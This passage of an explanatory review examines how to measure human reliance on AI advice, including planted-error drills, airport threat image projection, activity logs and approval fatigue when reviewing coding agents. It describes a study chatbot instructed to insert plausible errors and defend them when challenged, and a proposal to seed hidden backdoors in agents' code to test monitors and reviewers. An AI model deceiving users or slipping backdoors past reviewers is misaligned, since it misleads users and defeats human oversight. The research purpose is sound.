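In the group without highlighting, people switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right (the RAIR) and 28% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to random switching. This suggests they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the group's high RSR as a sign that they could. With highlighted words, the rates were 39% and 31%, so highlighting seems to have helped a little. But the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the AI's answers were no better than chance in this set of reviews.

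Other kinds of explanation have raised one ratio and lowered the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted more correct advice when explanations used similar examples than when they used features of the case, so RAIR was higher. But people shown examples also gave up more of their own correct answers than people given no explanation, which lowered RSR by somewhere between 1% and 25%.

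A score that pools right and wrong advice would have hidden this trade-off. If an AI is usually right, such a score tends to rise when people accept more of its advice, even if they are no better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so they showed no sign of having become better at spotting errors.

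### Relying too little, or in the wrong cases?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the traditional view can also lead to contradictory conclusions about reliance. By that view's count, the radiologist made ten over-reliance errors and nine under-reliance errors, which suggests the radiologist should accept less advice. Yet accepting all of it would have raised the score from 81 to 84.

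Guo and colleagues avoid this by separating how often an operator follows the AI from how well the operator chooses when to follow it. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that the operator follows the AI when their answers differ. They compare the operator with an ideal chooser, who sees both answers and always picks the one more likely to be right.

In the example, an ideal chooser with perfect information would pick the right answer in all 34 disagreements and score 94. That chooser would follow the AI in 24 of them (71%). The radiologist followed it in only 19 (56%), and so under-relied by this definition.

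An ideal chooser allowed only 19 switches would use them all where the AI was right. That would leave five of the AI's correct answers unused, for a score of 89. The radiologist's shortfall of 13 points then splits into two parts:

- *Reliance loss*, from following the AI too rarely or too often: 94 − 89 = 5 points.
- *Discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases: 89 − 81 = 8 points.

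Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that teamwork could add, which is the ideal score minus the score of the radiologist or the AI alone, whichever is higher (94 − 84 = 10). This gives 0.5 for following the AI too rarely and 0.8 for choosing poorly when to follow it. The radiologist should follow the AI somewhat more often, but would gain more from choosing better when to follow it.

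This approach can also penalize some errors more than others. A missed cancer could lose more points than an unnecessary recall, whereas RAIR and RSR count every error equally.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, because they needed help recognising which answers were likely to be wrong.

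An older hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan had a different problem. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser with access to both sets of answers would barely have outperformed the AI alone. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown a benefit from combining people and AI, however well the participants behaved.

Campagner and colleagues object that this definition of appropriate reliance covers accepting the AI's correct advice but not rejecting its wrong advice. The objection is fair if a study reports only the reliance level. Studies should also report discrimination loss, which counts wrong advice that the operator accepted.

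A more serious problem is that the ideal score of 94 is calculated with hindsight. An operator could reach it only if something in each image showed whether the radiologist or the AI was right, and some AI errors may leave no such clue. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of estimate as an upper bound. They calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

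### Which measures do studies use, and who takes part?

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance with behavioural data and found 22 that met their criteria. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

| Measure | Studies using it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
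| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 5 |

In twenty of the studies, participants made a first decision before seeing the advice. In four, they saw the advice from the start, in some cases as part of a larger set of experiments. Most of the studies involved a fixed right answer and one-off encounters with the AI, so they show little about how reliance develops over months of use.

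Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people, most of them crowd workers paid to do short tasks online. They classified birds, solved mazes and judged hotel reviews, often with no relevant expertise, and seven of the studies used a simulated AI. This makes it risky to apply typical scores to professionals. Schemmer's participants adopted 30% to 39% of the correct advice they had first disagreed with. Clinicians in the ear-disease study adopted roughly 84%, but they had a much better AI and knew far more about the task.

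### Does asking for a first answer change the second?

Radiologists at work may see the AI's marks together with the image. In a two-step experiment, they have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which may affect how they treat it.

The evidence for such an effect is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others gave their own answer before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them tell good advice from bad. A two-step experiment might therefore underestimate how far people would be from the right amount of reliance when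 the advice appears immediately.

The first answer may not be independent of the AI either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people classified fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers observed that repeated contact with an AI could influence people's answers before they saw its advice on the next patient. If people absorb an AI's bias, more of their first answers will match its errors. RAIR and RSR would not capture this influence, because both leave out cases where the first answer already matches the AI's advice.

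### What happens to the cases where both agree?

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the operator's first answer matches the AI's. If the operator keeps that answer, they may have relied on the AI or on their own judgement, and it is impossible to tell which from the decisions alone. If the operator changes it, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word for what happened.

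This approach is reasonable for measuring changes of mind, but it excludes 66 of the 100 images in the example. In six of those, the AI confirmed a mistake. A doubtful radiologist might have looked again without the AI's advice, but stopped because it agreed. Under the traditional view, all six count as over-reliance, which may attribute to the AI errors that would have happened anyway. Neither approach can distinguish false reassurance from coincidence, but a comparison group that made a second decision without seeing any advice could help.

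Leaving out cases of agreement also makes the scores less precise. The radiologist's RSR of 0.60 is based on ten images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. In Schemmer's experiment, each person saw 16 reviews, and only about four would have counted towards each ratio. One different decision could change a person's score by 25 percentage points, so these scores are much better for comparing groups than for judging one operator.

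A more accurate AI produces even fewer cases that count towards RSR. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a radiologist is right in 70% of those cases, it takes over 1,400 images to collect ten that count. Adding AI errors on purpose produces more of these cases, but may give participants good reason to distrust the AI. Outside the laboratory, operators may not give an answer before seeing the AI's, and the right answer may not be known.

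### How much acceptance is too much?

Researchers have not agreed on an acceptance rate above which reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria that researchers have used. The table applies these criteria and the standards of Guo and Schemmer to the radiologist.

| Standard | Radiologist's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
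| Figliè: acceptance should not exceed the AI's accuracy | 85% against 84% | Slightly excessive |
| Figliè: acceptance should not be higher for wrong advice than for right advice | 62.5% against 89% | Not excessive |
| Figliè: giving up right answers for wrong advice should not be more common than giving up wrong answers for right advice | 40% against 62.5% | Not excessive |
| Guo: the operator should follow the AI as often as an ideal chooser when they disagree | 56% against 71% | Too low |
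| Schemmer: the final decisions should be more accurate than either the operator or the AI alone | 81% against 84% | Not appropriate |

Comparing how often operators accept the AI's advice with how often the AI is right is the weakest of these standards. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, the radiologist is right 70% of the time, and nothing in the images shows which of the AI's answers are wrong. The radiologist would be right about 82% of the time if they followed the AI in a random 84% of cases and used their own judgement in the rest, but 84% of the time if they always followed it. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, the most accurate policy is to rely on it always if it is better than the operator on average, and never if it is worse.

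## How can wrong reliance be found during live work?

In live work, nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the AI is right, so scores such as RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated unless the right answers later become known. An organisation can still work out what an operator's acceptance rate implies about their reliance, plant deliberate errors in the AI's advice, or review old cases once their outcomes are known.

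### What an acceptance rate can prove

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and an operator accepts 97% of its recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, but the operator rejects only 30. Even if all 30 of those were wrong, the operator accepted the other 70 wrong ones. Accepted errors therefore make up at least 7% of all recommendations and at least 70% of the AI's errors.

If the operator accepts only 80% of the 1,000 recommendations, they reject 200. Only 100 recommendations are wrong, so the operator rejects at least 100 right ones, or 10% of all cases.

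| Recommendations accepted, out of 1,000 | Wrong ones accepted, out of 100 | Right ones rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 970 | 70 to 100 | 0 to 30 |
| 900 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| 800 | 0 to 100 | 100 to 200 |

The gap between an operator's acceptance rate and the AI's accuracy gives the minimum share of cases in which the operator wrongly accepted or rejected a recommendation. When the two rates are equal, this minimum is zero. For example, if the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, an operator who accepts 900 recommendations may have judged every case correctly, or may have accepted all 100 errors and rejected 100 good recommendations.

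This arithmetic assumes that the AI's accuracy *on these cases* is known. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the operator who accepts 97% of its recommendations has let through at least 40% of its errors, rather than 70%. If it is right 98% of the time, the acceptance rate does not prove any over-reliance. An accuracy figure from another hospital, or from last year's patients, could easily be off by that much. Small batches are also risky, because an AI with 90% accuracy may well make six errors in one set of 100 cases and 14 in the next.

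A sound result does not prove that the operator was careless, since some errors leave no clue. Clicks and timing may suggest whether the operator looked, but they don't show what the right answer was.

### Reliance drills

A *planted case* avoids the problem of missing ground truth because whoever planted it knows the correct answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly impairing an AI's advice from time to time to see whether the operator notices. An operator who rejects the planted mistake passes the drill.

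The main example is a doctor who uses an AI to draft emails to patients. In about one email in 1,000, an instruction hidden from the doctor makes the AI add a small but medically important mistake. The email system blocks sending during the drill, so the mistake cannot reach a patient, and a doctor with an urgent message can suspend the drill. If the doctor tries to send the faulty email, the organisation tells them at once. Afterwards it checks for any harm and holds a debriefing. A doctor who fails repeatedly might be sent on a training course, and if many doctors fail, the organisation might change the procedure.

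The most important choice is which mistake to plant. Hunter and colleagues count someone as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The mistake must therefore be one that a competent doctor would avoid when working alone, but not so obvious that anyone skimming the email would catch it.

Hunter and colleagues presented their proposal without trial results, but they outlined a trial with about 150 medical students. Some would answer questions alone, some with an AI, and some with an AI and one or two drills.

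People who review the work of AI agents could face similar tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests seeding flaws, such as a code change containing a hidden backdoor, across the agents' work and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. It reports that, as of November 2026, no AI company had run or publicly shared a comparable test of its human reviewers. Because that share would measure monitors and reviewers together, a company trying to detect over-reliance would also need to record which flaws reached a reviewer, since reviewers can't reject a change that a monitor never passed on.

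### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted cases for decades. *Threat image projection* inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When a security screener suspects a prohibited item, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. If not, staff search the bag.

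The European Union's aviation security rules, as adopted in 2015, forbid any sign that a planted threat image is coming and require a message afterwards, even when the screener misses it. Each screener logs in individually, and the system must be able to keep their results for at least 12 months. Some airports use software that clears simple bags without showing them to anyone, and the rules forbid it from clearing planted threats. Screeners therefore still see the planted threats, but the test cannot reveal threats the software would wrongly clear.

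The largest body of evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025). In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, they analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years to find how many images are needed before differences between screeners' scores mostly reflect real differences rather than chance. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences. That is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups.

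Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, should be based on scores with a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9. Reaching these levels took an average of 214 and 481 images respectively, while the average screener saw 345 in half a year. The number of images needed rose over time because screeners got better at finding the planted items and their scores bunched near the top. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of screeners saw fewer than that.

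The scores did predict performance on more realistic covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across 1,184 of these tests, a screener's odds of passing were nearly 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in planted-image score.

These results show that planted cases can work at scale on the job, but they don't measure reliance on AI. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners had no advice to accept or reject. To test for over-reliance, researchers would need to plant threats that the detection software appears to have missed, then compare the screeners' results with those of others working without the software.

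### Can two questions identify an over-relier?

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout a session, but that personality questions could not reliably predict it. The same group, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, then tried to measure the rate directly in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025). They gave 147 people 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles about choosing medicines for fictional aliens. During the first ten minutes, the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong on every fourth puzzle, called a *probe question*.

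The researchers divided participants into an upper and a lower half by how often they followed recommendations that were not the best answer. Answers to two probes were enough to place people in the correct half with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding response time, general reliance on the AI and personality scores did not improve the accuracy. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, probably because almost anyone may rely on the AI when a puzzle is hard.

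Two probes were enough here, while airports need hundreds, because sorting people into two halves is much easier than scoring each of them precisely. These participants also probably differed from one another far more than trained screeners do. They were lay people doing one task in one sitting, with an AI that gave a wrong or second-best answer 40% of the time, so two probes might not predict how a radiologist will treat a much better AI a month later.

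A second experiment with 526 people used two probes to decide what kind of help each person would see. Tailoring the help this way made people who over-relied on the AI more accurate, mainly by withholding the AI's answer when the AI was uncertain. It did not improve accuracy for the others or for the group as a whole.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose an operator accepts 8 of 20 planted errors. The estimated rate of over-reliance is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 64%, so the operator may catch four in five errors or miss most of them.

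With one planted error in every 200 decisions, collecting those 20 results takes 4,000 decisions, or 40 working days for an operator who makes 100 decisions a day. At the rate of one in 1,000 suggested for medical emails, it would take 20,000 decisions. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side would take around 92 planted errors, or more than 18,000 decisions even at the one-in-200 rate. By then, both the AI and the operator may have changed.

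Planting more errors would speed up the measurement, but it would also change what is being measured. People are worse at finding rare things, and airports plant threats partly to make them less rare. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, planting one error in every 200 decisions increases the number of errors the operator meets by half. This may make the operator more watchful, which is good for safety but makes the score a poor guide to how they would behave without the test.

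Pooling results across operators is often more practical. Twenty operators with 20 planted errors each provide 400 results, enough to estimate their average rate to within about five percentage points. This could reveal a problem in a department without identifying anyone in it.

Planted errors also need to be scored alongside correct recommendations, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything gets full marks. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found a similar problem with cabin baggage. Some screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a planted threat, while others raised one on up to 19% of such bags, so a high score could partly reflect a readiness to flag anything. For checked baggage, which screeners did not see in person, half of the planted images were harmless bags, so the researchers could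 also count false alarms.

### Objections to planting errors

A planted error might hurt someone. The danger is small at an airport, because the bomb exists only on the screen and the screener checks the bag again. Blocking the email gives similar protection in the doctor's case. But some decisions are urgent or irreversible, and Hunter and colleagues accept that drills in nuclear command, for example, should be run only in a training environment. Training drills are safer but less realistic, since people may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake.

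Operators may also learn to recognise the planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Sometimes a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it. Screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

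The effect on scores may be modest. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, a follow-up experiment with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that threats at odd angles to the other items were easier to detect. They estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. That estimate does not cover implausible hiding places or images that screeners remember. In other fields, disguising test cases may not work at all. Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors will know if a patient is fake. A planted error in the advice about a real patient would be harder to recognise, but also more dangerous.

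Drills could also damage trust, and an operator who accepts a planted error may start rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues also worry that staff will become anxious or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend debriefings to explain the drill's purpose and warn against over-correcting. Telling operators which errors were planted should also help, because they can then ignore those errors when judging the AI. It is unknown whether these measures are enough. The proposed trial with medical students would test this, since lower overall scores in the group given drills could indicate under-reliance.

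The hardest objection to answer is that real errors may differ from the planted ones. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on planted images may not find 90% of real threats, though the scores are still useful for comparing screeners. They also want covert tests to continue, partly because screeners who only see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted.

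The operator's overall acceptance rate gives a rough check on the planted-error result. Suppose the operator who accepted 8 of 20 planted errors also accepts 97% of all recommendations from an AI that is right 90% of the time. The operator rejects only 3% of recommendations while 10% are wrong, so they must be accepting at least 70% of the AI's real errors. That is above the 19% to 64% confidence interval for planted errors, so either the planted errors are too easy to catch or the AI's accuracy figure is wrong.

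### Finding out the right answer later

Nobody can plant an error they haven't thought of. Outcomes can eventually reveal such errors, if someone keeps track of them.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a systematic record of AI-generated research and code. For a random sample of outputs, a company would log whether a person reviewed the work, what kind of review it was and how much AI assisted the review. It would later add any defects found, how severe they were and how long they took to find. Defects in work that a person had approved would count as wrong recommendations that the reviewer had accepted.

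A low defect count in such a record may mean that the work was good or that nobody has found the defects yet. Recent work will look better because its defects have had less time to emerge. Outcomes may also be known sooner when the operator follows the AI's recommendation than when the operator rejects it. For example, a patient called back because of an AI's mark gets a biopsy that shows whether the mark was correct, but if the radiologist dismisses the mark, the patient may get no further test for years.

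A second review can provide an answer sooner. The second reviewer should judge the case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision, since either could lead them into the same mistake. The sample must include accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones, because reviewing only rejections can reveal under-reliance but not over-reliance.

Suppose an operator accepts 970 of 1,000 recommendations. Second reviewers examine all 30 rejected ones and find that 20 were wrong and 10 were right. They also examine a random 100 of the accepted ones and find seven wrong, which suggests about 68 wrong ones among the 970. The AI therefore made roughly 88 errors, and the operator accepted about 77% of them. This method needs no prior figure for the AI's accuracy, but with seven errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate among accepted recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from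 3% to 14%. The second reviewers will also make some mistakes.

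## What do an operator's actions on the screen reveal?

Software can record an operator's clicks, pauses, edits and overrides as they happen, long before anyone knows the right answer, but these actions are hard to interpret. A radiologist who accepts an AI's mark half a second after it appears can't have examined the image in that time, but may have studied it for two minutes beforehand and reached the same conclusion.

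Most of the actions in this table can point to either over-reliance or resistance, and all of them have innocent explanations.

| Action | Possible over-reliance | Possible resistance | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before deciding | Accepts too fast to have looked | Rejects too fast to have looked | The case is easy, or the operator had already decided |
| Opening the evidence | Accepts without opening the file or image | Rejects without opening it | The operator already knows the case |
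| Checking sources | Never follows the AI's references | Looks only at sources the AI did not suggest | The operator knows the fact, or the links are slow |
| Editing after pasting | Leaves whole paragraphs untouched | Rewrites text that was right | The text was good, or had to match a house style |
| Switching between AI and task | Returns to the AI for every small step | Never returns to it | The operator is comparing the two line by line |
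| Reversing a decision | Drops their own answer on seeing the AI's | Accepts, then repeatedly undoes it | New information arrived |
| Overriding manually | Almost never | Almost always | The AI is very good, or very bad, at this kind of case |

### Time, sources and edits

Operators who take longer to decide may still over-rely on the AI. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in X-rays of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Johnson told 28 of them that the disease was life-threatening and put a larger bonus at risk. This group took longer over the AI-assisted diagnoses than the others did, and over-relied on the AI more.

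Johnson also looked at cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer tripled the odds of keeping the right answer. In the high-stakes group, extra time made almost no difference (the two odds ratios multiply to 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). These estimates don't support Johnson's description of people under high stakes as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took. Longer decisions in the low-stakes group were also associated with rejecting more of the AI's correct advice, so slowness there may have been a sign of stubbornness as much as care.

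The AI's wording also affects how quickly people respond. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people responded much more slowly to extremely persuasive explanations. Timing started only when the whole explanation was on the screen, but people may still have been reading it.

People rarely check an AI's sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources in earlier studies. This is probably partly because checking is inconvenient. Participants in that paper's own study could open the evidence beside the AI's claim, and they reported using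 it in their decisions whether or not the AI also gave an explanation.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that operators who rely heavily on an AI and do little checking may be over-relying on it even when the usual scores look fine, as they can when the AI is rarely wrong. But people can open a source without really checking the AI's claim. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some people who trusted the chatbot used the chatbot itself to verify its claims, and others consulted outside sources but still deferred to it when they were unsure. The researchers could not infer most participants' reliance from behaviour alone.

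Edits are also ambiguous, because a person can tidy the grammar of a pasted paragraph and leave a false date in it. One experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected the AI's text. Telling an edit from a correction requires knowing what was wrong in the AI's text.

### How much of the necessary evidence did the operator check?

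Clicks are more informative when researchers know which evidence a decision requires. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The students could check its diagnoses against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. The log therefore recorded exactly which readings had been on the screen.

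For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify it. They then calculated a verification score, the share of those readings that the student opened before ordering a repair:

verification score = necessary readings opened / necessary readings

The average score was about 0.60. On the last of 14 faults, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. These students had averaged 0.49 during the first nine faults, when the aid was working properly, compared with 0.89 for those who later caught the error. This is useful for live work because the low scores appeared before the aid had made a mistake. But only six students caught the error, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

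About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. They may have misunderstood the readings or discounted them, but the log doesn't show which. A detector based on the verification score would have missed these students.

The experiment also showed that people can rely on one function of a system and doubt another, a difference that a single reliance score for the whole system would have hidden. Half the students had experienced two missed alarms in training, while the rest had only heard that the aid could fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students with that experience failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80% of the others. The students who had experienced missed alarms also clicked on more readings when no alarm was showing, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but they checked the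 aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly.

Most workplace screens display many readings continuously, so operators can check them without clicking, and only an eye tracker might record those checks. Someone also has to decide which evidence is necessary, which is feasible for a faulty valve but much harder for a legal memo or a holiday itinerary.

### Five patterns in 77 people's logs

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, searched screen activity for signs of over-reliance without deciding in advance which actions mattered. They recorded 77 people, with an average age of 22, using a chatbot based on GPT-4. The chatbot had instructions to make plausible errors and defend them if challenged. Participants had 15 minutes for each piece of work:

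- **Quiz:** They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. The over-reliance score was based on how much worse they did with the chatbot, which recommended a wrong ranking.
- **Summary:** They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The score was the share of 11 planted errors that ended up in their summary.
- **Trip planning:** They gathered information for a trip to Copenhagen. The score was the share of 20 planted errors, such as wrong admission prices, left in their plan.

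A browser extension logged mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second. They compressed each window into a short list of numbers using an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to reconstruct the original data from the compressed version. Windows containing similar activity should get similar numbers, so a clustering program could group them.

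The program found 154 clusters. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 whose over-reliance scores were similar in the data used to build the clusters and in separate test data. Scores were significantly high or low in 18 of these. They read typical sequences of actions, compared them with participants' accounts of their strategies, and described five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
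|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip planning | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with editing |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip planning | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page, with pauses, near the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | Switched pages three or four times in ten seconds, ranking one item at a time | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked a series of items |
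| Navigating and editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and copied or pasted a long passage | Went to specific places and made small changes |
| Hesitating | Quiz | Paused on the task page, then typed and deleted text on the chatbot page | Pattern absent |

The hesitation pattern is the most surprising. A detector that treated pauses as a sign of careful thought would have missed the nine people who showed it. They probably were thinking, since their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One reported disagreeing with the chatbot until it "convinced me". Liu and colleagues suggest that these people sensed a problem but did not look for evidence elsewhere, which resembles strong automation bias.

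The chatbot's instructions may have contributed to this pattern. It defended its errors whenever anyone questioned it, so asking it for clarification was a poor way to find the truth. If it had admitted its mistakes, pausing and asking the same question might have led to a better answer.

A more general weakness is that the study gave each person only one over-reliance score per task and applied it to every window. If someone carefully corrected a museum's opening hours but left ten other errors in the plan, the window containing the correction would still get a high score. The logs therefore can't show when over-reliance occurred.

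The clusters also show only correlations, and the link with copying and pasting comes partly from the scoring, because anyone who pastes long, error-filled paragraphs into a travel plan without editing them will leave more errors in it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or not knowing that chatbots invent facts could produce similar behaviour.

It is unclear how far the patterns would apply elsewhere, because none of them appeared in all three tasks and the participants were mostly young people doing low-risk work. Liu and colleagues did not build a live detector, and they say they had too little data to develop a predictive model.

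### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands for programmers, produce a simpler record. The agent asks permission to run a command or change a file, and the programmer approves or refuses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep answering these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

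Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. Other warning signs are fewer disagreements over time and fewer requests for information when the stakes rise. They did not test these signs, and they warn that monitoring operators is a form of workplace surveillance. Operators might also learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it.

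Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That proves over-reliance only if more than 3% of the requests deserved refusal, and most were probably for safe, routine commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do not approve everything out of habit.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the difference, but testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. Anthropic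 published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People did much better in a public browser game about approving an agent's commands. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions and found that the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. But players knew they were looking for threats, and 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command and did not know the experiment was about spotting it, conditions closer to those of ordinary work.

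Changes over months are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during this period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

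Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because they would expect reviewers whose trust was well founded to keep inspecting the code as closely. But comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had less to criticise even if they read every line, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers took more care.

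Interviews give some support to fatigue as an explanation. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure, so repeated approval need not mean growing trust. Some requests also give the operator too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. A quick approval may therefore mean that the screen showed nothing useful to read.

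Operators who are careful in one part of the job may not be careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Finished code may show no trace of a command that read a password file or deleted data. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many teams may have no record to examine.

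### Resistance leaves fewer traces

An operator who stops using an AI generates no decisions to analyse. The general practices that abandoned their AI stethoscopes would have left the same empty log whether the doctors distrusted the device, found it slow or had no suitable patients. Raees and Papangelis note that people may avoid an AI because they are confident in their own ability or consider its advice inferior. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also gave practical reasons for working without an agent. Of these developers, 59% said doing the task themselves was sometimes faster or easier, and 51% said they sometimes wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill.

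Workarounds can combine resistance to one system with heavy reliance on another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that turns off all permission requests, and reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with requests bypassed. Users who bypass requests are resisting the safeguard and relying more on the agent. They also are not counted in the 97% approval rate, which includes only requests that someone answered.

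Automatic approval may still be a reasonable choice if the operator watches the agent in other ways. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, in which case a log of approvals alone would make it look as if they had stopped supervising.

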